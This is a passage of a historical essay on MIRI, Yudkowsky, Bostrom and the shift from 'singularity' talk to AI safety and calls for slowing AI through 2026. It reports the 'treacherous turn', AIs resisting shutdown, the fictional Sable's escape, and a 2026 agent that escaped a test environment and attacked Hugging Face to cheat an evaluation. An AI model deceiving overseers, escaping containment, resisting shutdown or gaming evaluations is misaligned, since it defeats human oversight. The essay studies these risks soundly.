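Most of the replacement terms were older than MIRI. People now called the event an "intelligence explosion", Good's 1965 phrase, and the machine a "superintelligence", which Bostrom had been writing about since 1998. Yudkowsky had called a safe version "Friendly AI". MIRI's 2013 review called the problem "superintelligence control", and a year later MIRI wrote of "aligning superintelligence with human interests". "AI safety" became the usual name for the field, and "alignment" for its central problem of making an AI pursue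 the goals its makers intend, or goals that are good for people.

### What the narrower terms made clearer

Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon had already tried to shed the old associations in a 2012 survey, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They set aside several claims that people linked to the word "singularity", such as the claim that intelligent machines would be conscious. They argued that human-level AI has a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would probably follow, and that the result could destroy everything we value or benefit us enormously, depending on whether anyone controlled it.

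*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) drew the same line between an intelligence explosion and a general economic speed-up, which people by then often called a singularity. It also returned to Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more. The reaction doubled every two minutes, and Enrico Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. Without the delay, a figure of 1.0006 would have meant doubling every tenth of a second. Fermi understood this beforehand, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for a machine that redesigns itself.

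Yudkowsky described three possibilities. If improvements bring diminishing returns, progress fizzles out and AI never replaces most skilled people. If each improvement leads to slightly more than one other, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and people have some time to react. If each improvement quickly leads to well over one other, a single machine might outpace everyone. Distinguishing these cases helps people see what they disagree about, which is hard when all three are called the singularity. Yudkowsky added that even the third case was "not necessarily a bad thing", since the outcome would depend on the machine's goals.

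Retitling *Facing the Singularity* changed much less. The introduction to the book's website still said that "the human era will be over", almost a quotation from Vinge's 1993 abstract. Muehlhauser's preface, *My Own Story*, still called the event "the 'Singularity'", though it explained that Kurzweil's version was not required. A reader on the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page* thought the new title was a "political" move and a mistake. He argued that science fiction and Kurzweil had spent decades making "singularity" exciting, while "explosion" sounded bad and "intelligence" dull.

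Another reader worried about the preface, which describes how Muehlhauser lost his evangelical Christian faith and later discovered Good's argument. The reader feared that people would take it to mean "I used to have traditional religion. Now I have Singularitarianism!" Muehlhauser had already imagined a critic saying that he had lost one cosmic mission and gone looking for another, and he admitted that parts of this were true. He replied that the criticism did not address the evidence for an intelligence explosion, but he agreed that facts about his psychology were some guide to how far people should trust him.

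### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), published by Oxford University Press, did more than any other book to spread the new vocabulary. Early in the book, Bostrom explained that he would avoid the word "singularity" because people had used it in too many senses and it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Millenarians expect the world to be suddenly transformed into a perfect one, so Bostrom, himself a transhumanist, was dropping the word partly because of the associations behind the salvation critique. He said most of these associations were irrelevant to his argument, without endorsing the critique.

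Bostrom was equally careful with growth curves, which he presented but said his case did not need. By Robin Hanson's estimates, the world economy took 224,000 years to double when people were hunter-gatherers, 909 years when they farmed, and 6.3 years in the industrial period. The two transitions made growth about 250 and 140 times faster, so a third on the same scale would cut the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days. Bostrom also made fun of forecasters in his own field, who had often put human-level AI about twenty years away since the 1940s. He pointed out that twenty years is soon enough to get attention and may be about as long as the forecaster has left to work.

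Bostrom's main argument resembles Yudkowsky's. He stressed that almost any goal would give an AI reasons to gather resources and to avoid being switched off. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI with bad goals behaves well so that its makers won't correct it, then acts on those goals once it is strong enough. This is a direct problem for Goertzel's plan to raise artificial toddlers and learn from their behaviour, because such an AI would pass every test while it was weak.

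How serious this is depends on how well a weak AI can pretend to be safe. If a dangerous AI can pass every test, its makers learn nothing from a pass, since a safe AI would pass too. But if each test has an independent one-in-ten chance of exposing a dangerous AI, only about 12% of such AIs would pass twenty tests. Goertzel's approach could therefore work if early AIs are bad at hiding that they are dangerous.

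Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) credited Bostrom's book, more than any other, with moving concern about AI from "silly" to "serious". Other writers kept using "singularity", the word Bostrom had tried to get rid of. Pacific Standard ran the headline *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* traced his ideas back to the "fractious quasi-utopian movement" he had joined two decades before. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016) discussed his book under the heading "Technological Singularities" and expressed concern that "at best implausible" ideas would catch on.

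Good's argument lacked evidence, and the new vocabulary did not provide it either. Thorstad (2024) still calls the claim "the singularity hypothesis". According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he found that many of Bostrom's examples describe what rapid AI improvement would be like without giving a reason to expect it. He thought others restate the hypothesis, such as the suggestion that an intelligence explosion might require only one more insight about software.

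### Mathematics, and fewer public appeals

MIRI hoped to make its concern respectable in a different way, by turning parts of it into mathematics. One example is the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose a program may replace itself with a better version only if it can prove that the new version will do no harm. The new version will take an action whenever it proves that the action is harmless. So the old version has to prove, without seeing its successor's proofs, that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out if both versions use the same logic. A consistent system that can do arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. The program could trust a successor that used a weaker logic, but then the logic would get weaker with each generation.

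MIRI chose mathematical problems partly because a mathematician who thinks superintelligence is nonsense can still enjoy working on them. MIRI thought academics paid little attention to its strategic arguments because those arguments rested on assumptions that many academics did not share, such as the orthogonality thesis. When it posted a draft of one mathematical result, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented within hours. His comment was good for MIRI's standing, but he could find the logic interesting without having an opinion on whether AI was dangerous.

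MIRI left most of the public persuasion to Bostrom's institute at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge, which had "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match". MIRI gave six general talks in 2013, to a total of 195 people by Muehlhauser's guesses, far fewer than a single Summit used to draw. Two events in the San Francisco Bay Area drew about 65 and 75 people, mostly close friends of MIRI, and received no major press coverage.

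Visits to MIRI's website still about doubled. Singularity.org averaged 14,843 visitors a month from July 2012 to February 2013, and the new site at intelligence.org averaged 28,613 from March. The increase came without a Summit to bring people in, so the new name evidently didn't drive readers away. But MIRI didn't explain the increase, and it had also redesigned the site and begun using social media more. Newsletter subscriptions rose by only about 10%.

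Writing about how to reason worked better than direct appeals at bringing people to MIRI. When Muehlhauser asked new donors and researchers how they had first come across MIRI, many named the Harry Potter novel, and Yudkowsky's blog posts on rationality were the next most common answer. MIRI had also handed out more than 2,500 paperbacks of the novel's opening, which break off in the middle of chapter 17. That chapter got unusually many visits online, so Muehlhauser guessed that 100 to 400 people a month were finishing the paperback and reading on. According to MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), the people who had contributed most to its research had read and been influenced by the blog posts.

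This evidence is one-sided, because Muehlhauser questioned only people who had already become useful, so he could not tell how many readers of the novel did nothing. Fans of Yudkowsky were also more likely than strangers to hear about MIRI's workshops. Still, direct appeals had produced few results. Muehlhauser thought talking to strangers about superintelligence at networking events had achieved almost nothing, while talks to effective altruists had led to some donations.

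### How AI researchers came to take it seriously

Concern about superintelligence suddenly became much more prominent in 2014. Bostrom's book came out that summer, and in August Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The website Edge.org's annual question for scientists and other thinkers was about thinking machines in 2015. MIRI considered some of the replies close to its own views, including one from Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI.

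A group including the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015, the institute brought AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence together in Puerto Rico. It then published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Many leading AI researchers signed it, and Musk gave $10 million for the research. That December, Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, which promised to develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit.

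In 2016 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four other researchers, some of them at Google and OpenAI, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Their main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or disable its vision if it was rewarded for seeing no mess. These are small versions of the problems Yudkowsky had worried about, but the paper argued that they were worth solving even if readers did not believe in extreme scenarios about superintelligence. The term "AI safety" now covered both people who expected extinction and people who wanted reliable robots, so the field's growth is a poor measure of how many researchers shared MIRI's fears.

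The change of words probably contributed less to the surge in public attention in 2014 than the book or the progress of AI. MIRI changed its name in January 2013 but received little more public attention that year. It credited the 2014 surge mostly to others, naming Bostrom, Hawking, Musk and the organisations at Cambridge and in the United States. Some academics had also engaged with the idea under its old name. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published a long paper, "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", and a journal devoted a special issue to replies, but no wave of public concern followed.

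AI had also improved a great deal since Chalmers wrote. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The next year, shortly before Google bought it, DeepMind showed a program that had learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Even according to Quillette, which gives Bostrom's book so much credit, politicians began to pay attention mainly because OpenAI had built systems like those he described. The vocabulary may have mattered more among AI researchers. It is hard to imagine Google's researchers using "singularity" in the title of their 2016 paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The word "safety" let them work on the subject without appearing to join a movement.

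### "Largely failed"

As the field grew, MIRI lost faith in its own contribution. In 2017 it had started a new and mostly secret line of research, looking for a different way to build AI so that people would understand its workings from the start. Engineers train modern AI by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network little by little to improve its outputs. Nobody designs the resulting system in detail, so it is hard to know what its goals are.

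In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director in 2015, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Because MIRI had published so little of the work, outsiders could not tell either. Part of the trouble was that progress had been slow, and Soares thought that alignment researchers were working to a deadline, so slow progress might be no better than none.

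MIRI's plan did not fail for lack of money. The institute spent more than $7.4 million in 2020, about six times what donors had given it in 2014. Its largest supporter was Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, whose co-founder had declined to recommend the institute in 2012. MIRI's leaders were still "quite pessimistic" about most of the approaches other researchers were taking, so when their own plan failed, there were hardly any others they believed in.

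### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke and MIRI had not adopted the policy, but the pessimism was serious. He had said much the same to other researchers the previous November. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises his position as being that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible plan. In his view, people should therefore aim to improve the log odds of survival, and think of each improvement as dying with more dignity.

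If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p / (1 − p). Measured in log odds, doubling the odds is always the same gain, whether it raises the probability from 1% to about 2% or from 50% to 67%. This gives people a reason to keep working when their efforts can barely change the probability. It also discourages desperate gambles. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and a wild scheme is equally likely to double or halve the odds. The average probability rises to about 1.24%, but the average log odds do not change. Yudkowsky warned readers against desperate schemes, and against abandoning their ethics because the situation looked hopeless.

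The reply accepted, for the sake of argument, that the outlook was this bad, but called the idea of dying with dignity demotivating and depressing. It suggested thinking instead in terms of "outs", a card-game term for the cards that could still win a losing hand. In 1998 Yudkowsky had said that the probability that everyone would die hardly affected his dedication to the singularity. With "dying with dignity", he was again looking for a way to keep working that did not depend on expecting to survive, though now the work was meant to prevent the deaths.

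### "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky gave his reasons at length in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, which he called "a poorly organized list of individual rants". He wrote that he would accept an AI powerful enough to be decisive if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought alignment was possible in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a safe superintelligence in about six months.

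Yudkowsky thought most of the danger came from having to succeed on the "first critical try". Scientists usually solve hard problems by failing repeatedly, but he expected the first serious failure with a sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone. In 1998 he had told Bostrom that he saw no way to find out whether superintelligences would be moral "short of trying it", and by 2022 the lack of any other way to find out was his main reason for expecting disaster.

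He did not think people could just decide not to build such an AI. The chips needed to train it were everywhere and the methods kept improving, so two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, perhaps five others would be able to as well. If the leading developers held back, they would only delay the danger, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Building a weak, safe AI would not be enough either, because somebody else would soon build a strong one. He compared this to building a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop anyone else from destroying the world.

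So he thought the first group to succeed would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he said he was not recommending it. An AI able to do that would also be able to kill everyone. Like his plans of 2000, this makes the fate of humanity depend on one small project.

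Yudkowsky's main technical argument was that training can correct an AI's behaviour only while the AI is too weak to kill its developers, who must then hope that what it has learned still holds when it is much more powerful. Some problems will appear too late for anyone to study them. For example, an AI might start deceiving its makers only once it was clever enough to see the advantage. Lacking better information, Yudkowsky guessed that about half of the problems with superintelligence would first appear after an AI had become powerful enough to kill its developers.

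### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who had attended MIRI's 2012 workshop and later led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, answered the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed with much of the list. He noted that researchers in most fields choose problems they have some chance of solving, whereas people work on alignment because it matters, and nobody has made sure it can be solved.

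Christiano's first objection was that Yudkowsky often confused the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepted the first claim but rejected the second. The first crew to land on the Moon also had to get the landing right the first time, but NASA had tested the spacecraft on many earlier flights.

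Yudkowsky had conceded that weaker systems would provide "all sorts of information", so he and Christiano disagreed about how much of it would still apply later. If AI improves gradually, people will see clumsy attempts at deception before skilful ones and can work out how to detect them, but they may not get that chance if it improves in a sudden jump. Christiano also doubted that safety required a single pivotal act. He thought many smaller uses of AI, including in alignment research, could reduce the danger step by step.

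Christiano was right that the first claim does not imply the second, and *AGI Ruin* needs something close to the second to justify near-certainty. But his optimism depended on gradual progress, which neither he nor Yudkowsky could demonstrate in 2022. Goertzel and Yudkowsky had disagreed about the same thing in 2010. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* thought Christiano's predictions had since done slightly better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano had apparently lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff as he defined it.

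Most of the argument in *AGI Ruin* is about the lack of time to solve alignment before somebody builds a superintelligence. Someone who accepts the whole argument can therefore still try to delay superintelligence instead of giving up. By 2024 MIRI expected to give policy and communications a higher priority than research.

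## 2023 to 2026: Public warnings of extinction, and technology leaders' return to the word singularity

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people who had never thought about superintelligence were using AI. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute released an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it, because he thought it asked for too little. On 29 March TIME magazine published his article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wanted governments in every country to stop all large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, with no end date.

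If a country outside the agreement kept a large data centre running, he wanted member countries to be willing to destroy it in an airstrike. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was needed to reduce the danger from large training runs. He ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a nuclear war, which some readers mistook for a proposal to start one.

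His main reason, as in "AGI Ruin", was that people would have to succeed on the first critical try. He wrote that if anyone held AI to the engineering standards of a bridge for a couple of thousand cars, the whole field would have to shut down the next day. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to a question at a White House press briefing. In 2000 he had thought the safest path depended on avoiding interference from politicians and attention from television.

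In 2016, Yudkowsky still doubted that laws could delay AI for long. He told Horgan in the interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would do so "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". If he were king of the world, he would mostly repeal laws and hope that the economic boom earned him enough goodwill to set up a secretive AI research project on an island.

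By 2023 he was asking for such a law, though he had not become much more hopeful about getting one. If governments agreed to it, he wrote, he and his partner would hold each other and say that "a miracle happened". He thought people hearing about the danger for the first time deserved to know what it would take to avoid it.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies kept trying to build the technology they had warned about. They could all sign because the statement did not say how large the risk was or what anyone should do about it. MIRI later quoted it in its own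 case for government action.

### MIRI goes back to the public

In December 2023 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part in a US Senate forum on AI. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) still described MIRI as studying the technical problem of making smarter-than-human AI safe. In January 2024 he announced that this research was no longer MIRI's main job. MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment research would advance fast enough to prevent extinction, but ChatGPT had made people, including policymakers, much more willing to discuss the risk. Later that year, MIRI gave its communications staff the single objective of persuading the major powers to shut down worldwide development of the most capable AI systems.

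MIRI shifted its spending from research to outreach between 2024 and 2025. According to its *Financial Statements*, it spent $3.2 million on research and $1.8 million on outreach in 2024, and $1.8 million on research and $3.8 million on outreach in 2025. Its spending on advertising rose from $250 to $350,309. In the notes to the same accounts, MIRI still says that it pursues its objective by studying "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior", which would have been a better description of its work in 2013.

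In that year MIRI had decided to spend less effort explaining its mission to the public, after finding that such efforts achieved almost nothing. Public outreach about superintelligence worked much better once people had a chatbot on their phones. But MIRI's account of its own past was still incomplete. In an appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) said that from 2000 to about 2022 it had mainly worked on making superintelligence possible without catastrophe, which omits the months when its founders wanted to build superintelligence as soon as they could.

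### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a bestseller. They argue that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone.

The book's argument starts from how companies train modern AI, which they grow more than they design. In 2004 Yudkowsky had worried that programmers would write down the wrong goal, but in the process the book describes, nobody writes one down. Training selects for good behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards. The book compares this with evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, and people later invented sweeteners that supply none, which nobody could have predicted from the fact that our ancestors needed to eat.

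A superintelligence would therefore probably want something strange, and people would be in its way or made of materials it could use. It would also be fast. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* says a machine could do a thousand years of human thinking in a month.

The book illustrates this with a fictional AI called Sable, which runs on 200,000 chips and thinks in a language its engineers cannot read. It escapes, recruits followers and criminals, and helps someone win money by gambling, which it uses to pay for a laboratory in a remote barn. By the end, its machines have boiled the oceans. The authors don't claim that it would happen this way. As with Deep Blue, they argue that it can be possible to predict the winner without predicting the moves.

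Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, told The Spectator that this was "crap". He said that nobody knew how to make machines intelligent, and that anyone chased by a killer robot could just shut the door. But shutting a door would not stop Sable, which does most of its early work through computers and the people it has hired. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, agreed with much of what the authors wanted, including regulation and international bodies able to halt AI work. But he put the chance of AI killing everyone at "2 percent or higher", while they were nearly certain of it, and he thought people had to weigh that risk against the diseases and other dangers that AI might help overcome.

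The point about training is not enough to justify the authors' near-certainty. Training might fail to produce exactly the goals people want and still produce goals compatible with human survival, and the example of sweeteners does not show how often that would happen. Even without I. J. Good's chain of improvements, the argument does establish that a developer who has only seen an AI behave well does not yet know what it is trying to do.

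### The treaty, and the advice of 2000

The book calls for an international treaty banning any work that could lead to superintelligence. Soares told The Spectator that, as a last resort, countries should bomb the data centres of a state that defied the treaty, even if that state had nuclear weapons.

MIRI's researchers had argued for such a halt four months before the book came out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compared four ways the world might handle AI, including light regulation like today's and a stand-off in which countries sabotage one another's projects. It found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one, in which countries build the means to halt AI development and then use it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues later drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China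 would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, and inspectors would keep track of the chips. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe.

Twenty-five years earlier, Yudkowsky had told his readers to oppose regulation of AI and evade it if it passed. The treaty addresses two of his reasons. He had argued that a ban in the western democracies would leave the work to rogue states, so the treaty has to cover every country, with bombers to enforce it. He had also argued that no court could verify that an AI was friendly. Inspectors don't need to verify this under the treaty, because they count chips to check whether a large AI exists.

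His third reason was that any delay brought a war fought with nanotechnological weapons closer. This assumed that nanotechnology was a more urgent danger than AI, but he had long since come to see AI as the more urgent one.

The old plan, with its offshore copies and anonymous programmers, also shows how someone might defeat the treaty. A limit on computation can stop a project that needs 200,000 chips, but it gets weaker whenever somebody finds a way to do the same with fewer. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to outlaw research into better AI algorithms too. Such research is much harder to police than a warehouse full of chips, and banning it means forbidding people to work out and publish certain ideas.

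### The hope, with a condition attached

The draft treaty would postpone superintelligence. Its title includes the word "premature", and it would halt development "until AI development can proceed without these risks". Yudkowsky and Soares also propose postponing superintelligence, although the later part of their plan is mostly on their book's website.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, noted that although the two authors propose a treaty with no end date, "they seem to be in favor of eventually building superintelligence", presumably after a very long delay. They first want humanity to make some people much more intelligent. Bostrom describes these people as a team of "genetically engineered supergeniuses" who would help the planet through the transition.

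They think people must succeed on the first try, so it helps to have people who can tell a plan that will work from one that merely sounds good. An enhanced human also starts with human feelings, so nobody has to specify human values from scratch. Vinge had put his hopes in amplified human intelligence in 1993, and Yudkowsky had wanted people to work on it in 2002.

But Yudkowsky was extremely clever at nineteen, and he still used his intelligence to defend his plan to build a superintelligence that might kill everyone. Researchers with enhanced intelligence might do the same with better arguments. If the enhancement were genetic, they would also take decades to grow up, and many people now alive would die in the meantime.

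Yudkowsky has also kept the hope of a very long life. When Horgan asked him in 2016 whether he might become immortal, he answered that literal immortality seemed hard, since living more than a few trillion years would require physicists to be wrong about the fate of the universe. He could not really imagine himself a trillion years on, and expected only that each day he would want to live one more. He also said that good outcomes were possible but would take hard work, and that it was false to tell people they were on course for "great and wonderful times". He still sees the good future described in "The Singularitarian Principles" of 2000 as possible, but no longer believes that building a superintelligent machine quickly is the way to reach it.

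### Bostrom counts the deaths from waiting

Bostrom set out to measure the harm that a halt of many decades would do. About 170,000 people die every day, and he pointed out that everybody now alive will die anyway if nobody builds superintelligence. He therefore compared building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He rejected the more usual comparison with Russian roulette because the player starts out healthy.

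His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. It also assumes that a superintelligence that goes well would keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

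This compares building a superintelligence now with never building one. Bostrom then let people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate today, m₁ the rate after success and r the rate at which research shrinks the danger. Solving his equation for the best launch date gives a simple rule, which is to wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and then go ahead. He sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. Starting from a 50% risk of extinction, people should wait about nine years. Starting from 95%, they should wait about fifteen. If the risk begins below 19%, they should launch at once.

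On these assumptions, it would be right to switch on a machine with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everybody. But the death rate of 1/40 is too high for short delays. It would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, while the actual toll of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the population. Using that rate in the formula lowers the threshold to about 6%. The right figure is somewhere between these two thresholds, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

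Bostrom added many refinements, and under most of them he recommended delays of months or a few years. He argued that the best time for a pause is after developers have a system capable of the dangerous step but before they release it fully, because they can then study the actual system. He summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warned that a pause might come too early, making people unwilling to pause again. It might also push the work underground or into the military, or turn into a permanent ban.

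The result depends almost entirely on whom one counts. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people alive today, while Bostrom's earlier "Astronomical Waste" also counted future generations, which justified far longer delays. He hasn't withdrawn the earlier argument. In a preface to the online version of the newer paper, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said he had left the other perspective for later work. When questioned in the comments, he said he would not argue that the paper's stance was the one he would endorse all things considered.

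The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides only for himself, but whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everyone, and people's interests differ. Bostrom acknowledged that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. That makes Yudkowsky's early wish to save his grandparents easier to understand, but it doesn't settle who should get to choose.

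### Who says "singularity" now

By 2016 Yudkowsky had stopped using the word "singularity", which he thought had too many incompatible meanings. Most people who now use it in public are building AI or investing in it.

Kurzweil never stopped predicting the singularity. In 2005 he forecast that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people would merge with machines around 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The 2029 date seemed far too early to most AI researchers when he first proposed it, but it no longer does.

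Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the word singularity in June 2025 in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which combines the three schools that Yudkowsky had tried to keep separate in 2007. "We are past the event horizon" borrows the language of Vinge's school, though Altman goes on to describe what lies beyond the horizon in some detail. His "one smooth curve" of exponential progress is Kurzweil's idea. He calls the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is an early form of Good's idea.

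Altman's promises of cures, new kinds of work and "better stuff" are large, but tamer than those in Yudkowsky's "Apotheosis", which offered endless life and a permanent stop to poverty, old age and death. With abundant intelligence and energy, Altman writes, "we can theoretically have anything else". He suggests that by 2035 people might be starting to colonise space or connecting their brains to computers. He says they will still love their families, swim in lakes and have jobs that feel important to them.

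He also proposes that developers solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. By alignment he means getting AI to act on what people "collectively really want over the long-term", rather than on the short-term wants that social media feeds exploit. This is close to Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Altman's hope, like Yudkowsky's, depends on solving alignment first. They disagree about whether companies can do that while racing ahead, and Altman doesn't say what his company would do if it couldn't. He also doesn't mention extinction, though he had signed a statement about it two years earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI and its risks, replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine".

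Other people have taken up the early singularitarians' willingness to be replaced. Supporters of effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, want AI and the economy to grow as fast as possible, and its founders said they had no particular allegiance to biological life. Yudkowsky wrote something similar in 2000 about a "Shiva-Singularity", but he appealed to moral truth, while the accelerationists appeal to physics and markets. Others use his argument that people die while the singularity is delayed. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were a form of murder.

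Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, has a quieter version of the same disagreement with its critics. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) begin *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* with the sentence "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." They chose to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's book because they could find no standard statement of the case against them, a complaint Goertzel had also made in 2010.

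In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Musk responded to a post about this and other advances with "We are in the Singularity". Altman said much the same on a podcast that week and called what was coming "hugely positive". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also cites Brian Jackson, an analyst who disagreed. Jackson pointed out that the agent was still pursuing a task people had given it and OpenAI had been able to shut it down.

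It is reassuring that the Hugging Face agent could not resist being stopped. The fact that it was doing a task people gave it is not reassuring, because the AI that destroys the solar system in the Riemann hypothesis story from 2001 is also doing such a task.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also noticed that Altman's singularity, unlike the unmistakable break Kurzweil described, begins while daily life still seems normal. Any new ability can then count as another sign of it, so people who use the word this way are no longer making a prediction that could fail.

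### Calls to slow down, from the people building it

By the second half of 2026, many people inside the AI companies were calling for ways to slow AI research, a position distinct from both Altman's optimism and MIRI's treaty. In June Anthropic stated that the world would benefit if developers were able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI. In July the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Later that month more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to create the means to deliberately slow automated AI research.

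In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz admired the letter's careful wording. It asked governments to prepare for a slowdown without demanding one immediately, and it said "pacing" where others had said "pause" or "shutdown". It also did not spell out the full danger, which allowed more people to sign. Dean Ball, a signer and OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate".

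Ball's slowdown would still let AI improve faster than it did in 2026, while MIRI's treaty would stop AI from improving. Even so, Ball warned in September of "self-sovereign" AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread beyond human control, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By then, OpenAI had paused parts of its own development because of the Hugging Face attack.

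Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown that same month, and Altman and Musk backed him within weeks of announcing that the singularity had arrived. In a second essay in November, Amodei outlined a five-part law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*). It would give the government power to block risky training runs and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause. A short wait at a late stage is close to Bostrom's advice, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks the field lacks the basic understanding to make a superintelligence safe.

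The employees' warning is harder to dismiss as self-interest, because a slowdown would threaten the value of their own shares. Others who profit from AI may gain from warning about it, since rules can protect companies already in the lead and talk of danger makes a product sound powerful. The employees' letter shows that worry about losing control of AI had spread well beyond Yudkowsky's circle, though most of them presumably do not share his estimate of the odds, or they would have resigned.

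MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news service that covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction. MIRI hoped that readers interested in the other subjects would also read about extinction. Its staff had written newspaper articles calling for a global halt and appeared on Fox News, and its researchers had six papers on governance accepted at a workshop of a leading AI conference. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". In the autumn MIRI published a memo arguing that AI agents would soon be able to survive without human help, and updated an earlier one arguing that China had repeatedly shown it was willing to discuss AI governance.

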